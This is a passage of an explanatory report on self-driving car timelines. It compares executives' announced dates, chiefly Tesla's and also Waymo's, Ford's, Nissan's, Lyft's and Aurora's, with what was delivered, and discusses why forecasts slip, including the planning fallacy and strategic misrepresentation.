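# Missed self-driving timelines: why leaders overpromise and what it does to a programme's credibility

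## Driver assistance, driverless service and what counts as a promise

A self-driving timeline is a public statement about when a car will be able to drive without a person supervising it. Executives have issued such timelines for more than a decade and have missed many of them. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in many US cities, but they arrived later and in fewer places than executives had said they would.

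In July 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company's robotaxis (ride-hailing cars that drive themselves, or are meant to) would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year. A year later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), Tesla had expanded from Austin to only a handful of other cities in Texas and Florida, and often served just their outlying areas. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, all but 380,000 of them with a Tesla employee in the car to supervise it.

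That was a miss by any reading. It is harder to say how big a miss, because that depends on whether a car with an employee aboard counts, and on how many cars a city needs before its residents have a service. Most arguments about self-driving promises eventually run into similar questions of definition, so this section defines the terms first.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels describe how driving is divided between a human and a machine, though people often quote them as if they graded quality. The division depends almost entirely on who must watch the road and who acts when the system fails.

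| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Human | Human |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Human | Human |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates together | Human | Human |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | System | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives within set limits | System | System, by bringing the car to a safe stop |
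| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

Level 2 is driver assistance, and the person in the driver's seat is always responsible, however smoothly the car drives. The version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2, and Tesla now labels it "Supervised". At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when prompted. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where nobody in the vehicle has to supervise.

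A level describes what the designers intend a system to do, so under the standard a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver at the wheel. A company can therefore truthfully announce a Level 4 car that still has a test driver ready to brake.

The "set limits" of Level 4 matter just as much. They define the operating area, which engineers call the operational design domain: the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the designers or regulators allow the system to drive. A map shows only part of it. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reported one rider's account of a short journey that took an hour longer than it should have. The car could reach the destination but could not use the highway that led there.

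### The people behind a car that drives itself

A safety driver sits at the controls, supervises the vehicle and can take over. A safety monitor is a company employee who sits elsewhere in the car and can stop it but cannot drive it from there. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with safety monitors, and a Common Dreams photo caption from that week describes one in the front passenger seat of a "driverless" Tesla. ArenaEV described the monitor's job as sitting with a finger on a kill switch, and noted that all of the service's first 250,000 miles were driven with a monitor aboard.

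Other helpers work from a distance. In remote assistance, a person outside the vehicle gives the system information or advice when it cannot resolve a situation, for example by confirming that it may go around a parked lorry. The system still does the driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes, and so is the driver for that time. Bystanders cannot easily tell the two apart, and the distinction has become a point of dispute. In the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and argued that they cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4. Whether they do depends on what the operators did. Advice is compatible with Level 4, but the claim is doubtful if the design relies on a remote human to drive when the system fails.

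### Forecast, target and commitment

Executives talk about dates in at least three ways, and listeners tend to blur them.

A forecast is what the speaker expects: "I think we will be carrying passengers without a safety driver by December." A target is what the speaker has asked a team to achieve: "We are working towards removing the safety driver by December." A commitment is what the audience may rely on: "If you buy the car today, it will drive you without supervision by December."

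Forecasts, targets and commitments can fail in different ways. A forecast is wrong if the speaker misjudged the odds. A team can miss a target even if nobody misjudged the odds, since managers often set targets they expect to be hard to reach. A commitment creates an obligation, because someone may have spent money relying on it.

Musk's July 2025 statement, with its "probably", was a forecast. Three months later he gave both a forecast and a target in one earnings call. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reports that he expected to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year, a forecast, and planned to expand to eight to ten metropolitan areas by the same date, a target. "Expects" and "plans" are the reporter's verbs, which makes it harder to tell the two apart. People also usually drop the hedge as they repeat a date, from the earnings call to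 a headline to a conversation between shareholders.

### Words that several outcomes can satisfy

A promise also needs a finish line, and the industry's favourite words supply several at once.

In 2019, Musk forecast that Tesla's self-driving software would be "feature complete" by the end of that year. In software, the phrase means that every planned function exists in some form. It could therefore describe a car that attempts every turn, merge and junction but needs its owner to correct it several times an hour, or one that does all of this for years without a serious mistake. Most of the engineering work is in getting from the first car to the second, as a later section explains.

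"Driverless" can mean that the driver's seat is empty, that no employee is aboard, or that the car has no driving controls. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025) applies the word to a service with safety monitors. On the definition used here, that launch was not driverless, because a person in the car was responsible for stopping it. Tesla calls driving with no human watching the road "unsupervised", and it began offering some rides of that kind in Austin in January 2026.

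"Available" is an even looser term. At the start of September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the company was admitting riders gradually after tens of thousands had signed up, and put its total at 14 cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas after the same launches. In mid-October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now download the app and hail a ride. An executive who had promised service in San Diego "by mid-September" could therefore have honestly claimed success or admitted failure, depending on whether "available" meant open to some riders or to everyone.

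Coverage on a map raises the same problem. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars to serve its Houston operating area when it enlarged the area in October 2026. Someone living well inside the boundary could still struggle to get a ride. Even a car that counts as "delivered" may be one the customer cannot use. Tesla said in October that Cybercabs might reach buyers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that those buyers would have no way to use them.

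To overpromise is to announce a capability or a date that the evidence available inside the programme at the time does not support. It doesn't require lying, and a sincere optimist can do it for years. A missed date doesn't prove that a company overpromised, because a company whose data justified an 80% chance of launching by June will still miss June one time in five through bad luck. A company that announced June without such data overpromised even if it launched on time.

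The drawback of this definition is that outsiders rarely see the internal evidence, only the dates and outcomes. They can infer little from one miss, but a long run of misses in the same direction is hard to attribute to luck.

### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo runs the largest US service. In October 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it reached 15 major US cities. It is still expanding within those cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions made within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area.

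California's utilities regulator collects its own figures, which offer a check on the company's. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used them to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That fits the national claim and suggests that California supplies about 70% of the business. Hubbard also found that nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so total driverless mileage shows how far the cars drove themselves but overstates how far they carried people.

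Tesla carries passengers without a safety monitor in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. It added Fort Worth and San Antonio only in November. Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car there has a safety driver, so that service is driver assistance.

Two totals for Tesla's unsupervised miles circulated in October 2026, nearly 2 million and over 3.3 million, which caused some confusion. Both are correct, but they are for dates three weeks apart, and the fleet was growing fast enough to account for the difference.

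| Date in 2026 | Tesla's cumulative unsupervised robotaxi miles |
|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million |
| 18 October | about 3.1 million |
| 21 October | over 3.3 million |
| 2 December | over 10 million |

The July figure comes from Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, which Compton (2026) covered in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The September milestone comes from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The lower of the disputed totals, almost 3.2 million kilometres, comes from Tesla's third-quarter results. Tesla published them on 21 October, but *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) states that the figure was the total at the end of September.

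The 18 October total appears to exclude supervised miles, although its source leaves some doubt. The figure comes from Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, as reported in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief. The brief includes California among the places covered, and Tesla's cars there carry safety drivers, so the total could include supervised miles. However, Electrek's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) gives 558,000 miles without a monitor for Tesla's best week up to that point. Eighteen days at a somewhat lower average, about 430,000 miles a week, would add 1.1 million miles to the September total and bring it to 3.1 million.

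The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on 2 December probably include only unsupervised driving. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, observed that the company had not explained whether supervised driving was included. 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, reported that the rate on Tesla's public counter had risen from about 80,600 miles a day in mid-October to about 230,400. The earlier rate comes to 564,000 miles a week, almost exactly the unsupervised figure for that period. If the rate grew steadily, it would add about 7 million miles in 45 days, enough to raise the total from 3.1 million to 10 million without any supervised miles.

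The distinction between supervised and driverless miles matters because the supervised totals are much larger. By October 2025, Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles with FSD (Supervised), according to Quartz, and a human was responsible for all of them. Those miles are useful for training and for finding faults, but they are not driverless service, and adding them to a driverless record inflates it several hundredfold.

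Comparisons between companies need matching periods too. In late October Musk said the contest with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla logged 438,000 unsupervised miles in Austin in one week against Waymo's 406,000. Electrek pointed out that Waymo's number was a weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week that quarter with no human driver aboard, seven times Tesla's best week, and had driven 271.3 million such miles since 2020. The gap has since narrowed. Tesla's December rate works out at 1.6 million miles a week, about two-fifths of Waymo's spring average, but this comparison also favours Tesla because its figure is at least five months more recent.

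Counts of vehicles mislead more easily than counts of miles. On 4 December the Texas motor vehicle registry listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, 1,224 of them Cybercabs. Registration authorises a car to operate without a driver, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Kothari reported that Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on crowd-sourced sightings, put Tesla's entire fleet across all its cities at just over 1,300 that week, fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone. Waymo's fleets are even harder for outsiders to count because, as Herger noted, the company does not publish their size.

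Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a smaller service with a purpose-built vehicle that has no steering wheel. It began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and started charging for them in August 2026. Its launch date therefore depends on whether free rides count as a service.

Driverless trucks are also on the road, though there is little evidence of how many. A December 2026 item in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news aggregator, describes software that lets haulage firms log the driverless stretches of trips by Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI trucks without counting the hours as a human driver's. Firms would have little use for this software unless some trucks were running without drivers, but the item doesn't indicate how many. The meaning of "driverless" has also been unclear in trucking. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty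 driver's seat in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in that seat at the truck manufacturer's request, while maintaining that the software still did all the driving.

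## Announced dates compared with what was delivered

The table compares fifteen dated promises with what existed when each fell due. A promise counts as met if the capability existed by the date, at the scale the speaker gave. It counts as partly met if a service opened on time but lacked something the speaker had described. Remote assistance does not disqualify a service. If a speaker named only a year, the deadline is the end of that year.

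| Speaker and date | Capability | Due | What existed then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | Commercially viable self-driving in several models | 2020 | Hands-off driver assistance on Japanese highways | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" on any road, in any conditions | December 2017 | Driver assistance | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a commercial ride service | 2021 | A small ride service in Miami with safety drivers | Missed |
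| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Human drivers provided almost all of them | Missed |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | Missed |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 self-driving Jaguars in two years of production | About 2022 | Hundreds | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None | Missed |
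| Aurora, July 2021 | Driverless trucks hauling freight commercially | Late 2023 | Freight runs with safety drivers | Missed |
| Waymo, by January 2025 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Both open | Met |
| Musk, January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody else in the car | June 2025 | Paid rides with a safety monitor aboard | Partly met |
| Musk, June 2025 | A new car drives itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Completed on 27 June | Met |
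| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxi service for half the US population | End of 2025 | Monitored rides in part of Austin; safety drivers in the Bay Area | Missed |
| Musk, July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, in some places | End of 2025 | FSD (Supervised) | Missed |
| Waymo, by the end of 2025 | Service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | End of 2026 | All five open by October | Met |
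| Musk, January 2026 | Start of Cybercab production | April 2026 | Production under way, very slowly | Met |

### Tesla's forecasts from 2015 to 2020

*Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) quoted a magazine interview in which Musk forecast "complete autonomy" in "approximately two years". It described the goal as a vehicle that could operate in any condition and on any road. Musk also said the car had to be less likely than a person to have an accident. He thought regulators would need at least another year to approve the finished technology, and five or more in some places, so owners might have had to wait longer to use it. Fortune (2016) reported that he stood by the timeline the following June. At the end of the two years, Tesla was still selling driver assistance.

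In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full autonomy, which Musk described as Level 5 capability. He also expected a car to be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, according to Fortune (2016). The car would leave a home in Los Angeles, drop its passenger in Times Square and go off to park, without anyone touching anything on the way, even to charge it. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a forecast from January 2016 that an owner would be able to summon a car from across the country in two years. This was more ambitious than the New York drive because it described a product for every customer rather than a single demonstration.

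When Tesla announced its 2017 results, it confirmed that its coast-to-coast autonomous drive had not happened and said it planned to do it in 2018, according to The Drive's *Tesla Still Planning Coast-To-Coast Autonomous Drive*. Tesla missed that date too.

Owners have since come close. David Moss let a Model 3 drive from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without taking over. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that the trip covered 2,732.4 miles in two days and 20 hours, and Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes it as one of the first verified drives of its kind. A few weeks later, Alex Roy and a team covered the route Musk had named, from Los Angeles to New York. The Drive reported that the car did all the driving, including at the charging stops. Both trips relied on driver assistance. A Tesla has now covered the promised distance without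 an intervention, about eight years late, but nobody has shown one making the trip without needing a human.

At an event at Tesla's headquarters in April 2019, Musk predicted a million robotaxis the following year. Safe Home Alabama's *Tesla CEO Plans to Hand the Car Keys to Robots Next Year* explains that he meant to convert cars Tesla was already selling. The number is therefore less absurd than it sounds, because Tesla needed only software that could turn its customers' cars into taxis and permission to switch it on. Musk acknowledged that some places would not have given permission by then. No Tesla robotaxi operated anywhere in 2020, and even the Texas registry's count in December 2026 was only about 0.2 per cent of a million.

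The 2019 plan also relied on Hardware 3, the computer Tesla was then starting to fit to new cars. In April 2026 Musk conceded that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", because it has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. The Driven (2026) quotes him as adding that Tesla "did think at one point it would have that". If so, the promise was sincere, but it was still an overpromise, because nobody had yet run unsupervised software on the computer and Tesla could not have known that it would be powerful enough.

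### The promises for 2025

Musk said in January 2025 that Teslas would be in Austin in June "with no one in them". Stumpf (2025), in *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close*, credited him with the launch but noted that safety monitors were still riding in the cars on 31 December. The table lists this as partly met because the service launched in June but lacked a central part of the promised capability.

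The forecast for half the population failed by a much wider margin. Electrek (2026) noted that at the end of 2025, leaving aside the Bay Area, Tesla was operating in only part of Austin. Tesla would have missed the forecast even if it had opened all five places it had named for expansion on schedule. Stumpf added up the population of those five and the two Tesla already served, and got about 15.25 million people, or 4.5% of the country. Counting whole metropolitan areas would give a larger number, but still far less than half.

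Musk's fleet forecasts were easier to check and no more accurate. In October 2025 he expected 500 or more cars in greater Austin and 1,000 or more in the Bay Area by the end of the year. Stumpf reported fewer than 150 in the Bay Area and cited an estimate of about three dozen in Austin. The forecasts covered only ten weeks and concerned cars that Tesla makes itself.

In April 2026, Musk hoped to have unsupervised robotaxis in "a dozen or so states" by the end of the year, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). With less than four weeks left, Tesla runs them in two states, Texas and Florida.

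### How fast the date has moved

Tesla has long been giving dates for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, and those dates have slipped. The latest series began in July 2025, when Musk forecast it for the end of that year in certain places. In April 2026 he said, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter". In October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

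The December 2015 forecast was for December 2017, and the October 2026 forecast was for June 2027. The target therefore moved 9.5 years over a period of 10.8 years, a long-run slip of about 0.88 years for each year that passed.

The rate would be 0 if the promised date for unsupervised driving had not moved, and 1 if it had slipped by a full year every year. At 0.88, the wait shortened by about six weeks for each year of work, and it fell from two years to about eight months overall.

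The result depends heavily on where the count starts:

| Earlier forecast | Its target | Target moved by October 2026 | Time between forecasts | Slip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 2019 or 2020 | 6.8 to 7.8 years | 12.1 years | about 0.6 |
| December 2015 | December 2017 | 9.5 years | 10.8 years | 0.88 |
| July 2025 | End of 2025 | 1.5 years | 1.25 years | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | End of 2026 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 |

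The first row is based on a remark in Korosec's article that, only 15 months earlier, Musk had expected the technology to take five or six years. That more cautious forecast was also wrong, but by less. The last two rows are more worrying for a customer, because over the past year and a half the date has moved back at least as fast as time has passed. However, they cover short periods, and one on-time launch would end the run of delays.

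Musk proposed a similar measure at Stanford in October 2015, when he suggested judging progress in AI by whether one's predictions were moving further away or closer. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) applied the idea to his own forecast, which had just dropped from three years to two. By that measure, progress was accelerating. But the measure tracks the forecaster's confidence, which can rise without the car getting much closer to driving itself.

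The 0.88 figure also understates the slip, because Tesla is now promising less. The car promised in 2015 was supposed to work on any road. The first step Elluswamy described for 2027 is for owners to add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet. Lambert infers that these cars would drive themselves only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate. In October, the robotaxis operated in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads. Owners of Hardware 3 cars are excluded unless they trade in the car or have its computer and cameras replaced.

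The date Musk gave in 2015 was for working technology, with at least another year for regulators, whereas the 2027 date is for something owners can use. Adding that year moves the original target to December 2018 and lowers the rate to 0.79. This adjustment is small compared with the narrowing from a car that works everywhere to one that works in parts of six metropolitan areas. The 2027 date covers only the narrower product. The slip for a car that works everywhere is already more than 9.5 years, and nobody can calculate the total until that car is scheduled or delivered.

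Musk's reasons for the April delay also bear on how firm the new date is. He said Tesla would release the software gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe, and named complex intersections, poor road markings and weather as obstacles. He also saw no sense in a large-scale release while "major architectural improvements" were on the way. Electrek objected that improvements are always on the way, so the condition could postpone a release indefinitely. That is true of the condition as worded, but Musk tied the improvements to FSD 15, which he expected by early 2027 at the latest, and a release in the second quarter would be consistent with that. Electrek's objection would be borne out if Tesla released version 15 and then delayed again to wait for version 16.

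### The industry's targets for 2020 and 2021

Tesla's dates are the best known, but several larger and more cautious companies were just as wrong about 2020 and 2021. In an August 2013 press release, Nissan promised commercially viable self-driving in multiple vehicles by 2020, and aimed to offer it across its range within two vehicle generations. In 2020 it was selling ProPilot 2.0, a driver-assistance system that let drivers in Japan take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways.

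Ford made a more exact promise in August 2016, when Mark Fields, then its chief executive, announced a high-volume Level 4 vehicle for 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals, to carry passengers in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. A month later John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted in an essay that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. Later sections cover General Motors' target for 2019 and Uber's for 2018.

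Jim Hackett, who had replaced Fields in 2017, told the Detroit Economic Club in April 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." He kept the 2021 date for Ford's first self-driving car, but said its uses would be narrow and confined to a geofence because the problem was so complex. His admission was unusual because it came two years before the deadline, while most executives in the table let the date pass first.

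In 2020 Ford postponed even the narrower version of its service to 2022, citing the pandemic. In December 2021 a few Fords with safety drivers at the wheel began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami, using a system from Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed. The two carmakers shut Argo down in October 2022. Lyft had sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, the year in which most of its rides were supposed to be driverless.

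Waymo, the eventual leader, also misjudged the pace, as its 2018 orders show. In March 2018, Waymo and Jaguar announced up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars, to be built over the first two years of production, which they said could serve a million trips a day. In May, Waymo agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Both figures were maximums and arguably not promises, but Waymo would hardly have announced capacity for a million daily trips unless it expected to need a good part of it.

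Waymo had 1,500 Jaguar-based vehicles in May 2025, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's annual record of the field (Brooks, 2026). It had stopped taking new ones from Jaguar and was building 2,000 more with the supplier Magna, for a total of 3,500. That is less than a fifth of the number announced for about 2022. Waymo ran several hundred of the Chryslers and retired them in 2023.

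Aurora, the self-driving truck company, missed its original target by the least. When it agreed to go public in July 2021, it planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023. It later moved the launch to 2024 and then, in October 2024, to April 2025. It met that date, but an observer was back in the driver's seat within weeks. By the same calculation as before, its target moved about 1.3 years in the 3.3 years between the first forecast and the last, a slip of 0.4 years per year. Aurora had also promised less from the outset, because a freight route between two Texas cities presents far fewer situations than "any road".

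### Dates that held

On 27 June 2025 a new Model Y drove itself from Tesla's Austin factory to a customer's home across town. The trip took roughly half an hour and included highways. Musk had promised this specific capability for 28 June, and Tesla delivered it a day early. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla published a video and that Musk said nobody was in the car and no remote operator was in control at any point. The trip was a first for a company that had spent nine years selling the idea of a car with no human in charge. But it was only one car on one route, and Fortune could not tell whether Tesla meant it as a one-off test or the start of a new way to deliver cars.

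Cybercab production began in April 2026, as Musk had forecast in January. In October 2024 he had also given 2026 as the year, while warning that he tended to be a little optimistic about dates. Output was very low at first. In October 2026, according to 苏, Tesla put the Texas line's installed capacity at more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. That is about a hundred times the number registered in the state by early December. A "start of production" target is easy to meet, since the first few cars are enough. But the public could use the Cybercab within about five months, unlike Tesla's "feature complete" software.

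Waymo has recently met its announced plans more consistently. Brooks records that it opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised, and planned to add five more cities in 2026, for a US total of ten. By October it had 15 cities.

In each of these successes, the speaker made the promise within about a year of the due date, for a named place or a single event, and the company only had to repeat or slightly extend something it could already nearly do. Short notice was not enough on its own. The forecast for half the US population was missed although it had only five months to run, and it required a jump in scale that no company had made before.

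### Selection, and a forecaster who scores everything

Ten of the fifteen promises in the table were missed, but that proportion doesn't measure how often executives miss their dates, because people remember a promise partly because it failed. A company that opens in Atlanta on schedule gets a day of local coverage, whereas journalists were still writing about Musk's coast-to-coast drive nine years after he announced it. Bold promises get more attention than modest ones and are harder to keep, which biases any list further towards failure. The count also depends on how repeated predictions are treated. Musk forecast full autonomy within the year in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023, which could count as four failed predictions or as one mistake that he took a long time to correct. The successes in the table are no more representative, because somebody searched for them specifically.

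A fair count would need to include every dated promise from a fixed group of speakers over a fixed period, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. Brooks has done something close to this with his own predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel. He published them on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every January until 2050. He has added comments but has not changed the original wording or dates.

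Most of Brooks's predictions about driverless cars give the earliest year he expects something to happen. He predicted taxi services in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, so the first prediction held. In January, Brooks thought the second would hold too, because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove it wrong. Starting from 15 cities, Waymo would have to more than triple, which is still unlikely but much more plausible than growing fivefold.

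Brooks has also collected 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he found that none of those had come true, even late. He presents them as a reminder of how strong the hype was, so the collection has the same selection bias as any list of famous failures.

Brooks's own record looks much better, partly because of how he phrased his predictions. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event comes early. Nearly everything in this field comes late, so such a forecast will usually be right even if the forecaster has little insight, while the same delays make an executive's "by 2021" wrong. He still deserves credit for choosing that form in 2018, when, as he recalls, many readers thought him very pessimistic.

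He has been wrong in both directions. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, which he now considers far too optimistic. He was too pessimistic about driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within their operating area, which he did not expect before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He declined to score his forecast as simply wrong, because remote staff help the cars out of trouble and he argued that Level 4 cars should not need that help. This report's definitions allow remote advice, so by those definitions his date was wrong by about eight years.

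His judgement of Tesla also soon looked out of date. He wrote in January 2026 that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service", three weeks before it began offering some Austin rides without a monitor.

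## Why executives announce dates that engineers cannot meet

A long run of missed dates like Musk's has three main explanations besides bad luck. The executive may believe the date and be wrong, or may doubt it but announce it anyway because an early date attracts money, staff and customers. The date may also begin as a target meant to make engineers hurry and reach the public as a forecast.

The difference lies in what the speaker privately expected, so most of the useful evidence is inside the company.

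| Explanation | What the speaker privately expects | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | The announced date | Internal forecasts that match the public one; spending that makes sense only if the date holds |
| Strategic exaggeration | A later date, or no particular date | Later internal forecasts that the speaker had seen; early dates that appear when the company needs money |
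| Target repeated as a forecast | A later date, with some hope of the announced one | Plans that call the date a stretch goal; a separate, later date for budgets |

Waymo's 2018 vehicle orders, which made sense only if it expected to grow quickly, are some evidence of sincerity.

The explanations can also overlap. When Musk forecast the drive from Los Angeles to New York in 2016, he began, "Our goal is, and I feel pretty good about this goal". In July 2025 he followed his forecast about half the US population with "That's at least our goal". Both statements combine a target with a forecast, and Musk may not have distinguished between them himself.

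### Sincere error

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. They distinguished information about the project itself, such as its steps and how long each should take, from information about how long comparable projects took. People who rely on the first kind take an inside view, and they tend to build a story in which each step follows the last, leaving out the delays nobody has thought of.

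Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in a telephone survey of 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by their best-estimate date, and only 18 finished by the date they had predicted "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could". The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real overrun was longer.

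The forecasts were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). A supervisor who knew the usual overrun could have removed most of the bias by multiplying every estimate by 1.6.

People could make that correction themselves, but they seldom do. Buehler and colleagues found that participants blamed earlier delays on outside, temporary causes. An academic who blames last weekend's lack of progress on visiting in-laws, for example, will expect to get everything done this weekend. Musk similarly acknowledged past errors but remained optimistic in July 2023, when he forecast better-than-human driving by the end of the year and added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time".

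In a separate experiment, the researchers told participants to connect their past experience to the new prediction, and the optimism disappeared. In another, observers overestimated how long someone else would take. Brooks, an outsider to the car companies, likewise overestimated how long Waymo would take.

A thesis is a poor model of a self-driving programme in some ways. Students know that theses can be finished, but nobody had finished a driverless taxi by 2016. Unlike students, executives also have staff whose job is to report delays. The study shows that an honest person can be badly and repeatedly wrong about a date, but it can't show that any particular executive was honest.

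The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) opened *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020, and traced such overconfidence to four fallacies. The most relevant is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any early success lies on a smooth path to the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and his brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. A car that handles nine-tenths of a commute may still be far from replacing its driver, because the last tenth may consist of different and harder problems.

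Mitchell's second fallacy is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. Experienced drivers judge whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb without noticing that they are doing it, so they underrate how hard it is to program. Her third fallacy concerns names. Computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that a researcher who calls a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". The name "Full Self-Driving" can mislead customers, as a ruling announced in the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) concluded, and by McDermott's reasoning it may also mislead the people who chose it. The fourth fallacy, that intelligence can be separated from the body, has less to do with dates.

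Mitchell proposes an explanation but doesn't test whether executives who reason this way give earlier dates than those who don't. Extrapolation also sometimes works, as it did for Waymo's recent city launches.

At least one person avoided this error at the time. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer recalls writing in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be commercialised, or close to it, by 2021, because of the many unusual situations they would meet. He was right about the carmakers but arguably wrong about the field as a whole, since Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. He also chose which of his predictions to list. Even so, anyone setting a date in 2016 could have known the main reason for doubt.

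### Strategic exaggeration

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, accepts that planners tend to be optimistic but thinks this explains too little. In his account, the promoters of railways and bridges compete for limited funds, and the project with the most attractive estimate tends to win, so promoters deliberately understate costs and time. The tactic works because sponsors seldom abandon a project once building has started. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation, a term Jones and Euske had earlier used for the same behaviour in budgeting. Even Buehler and colleagues, who were looking for honest error, acknowledged that promoters of public works may exaggerate to win political approval.

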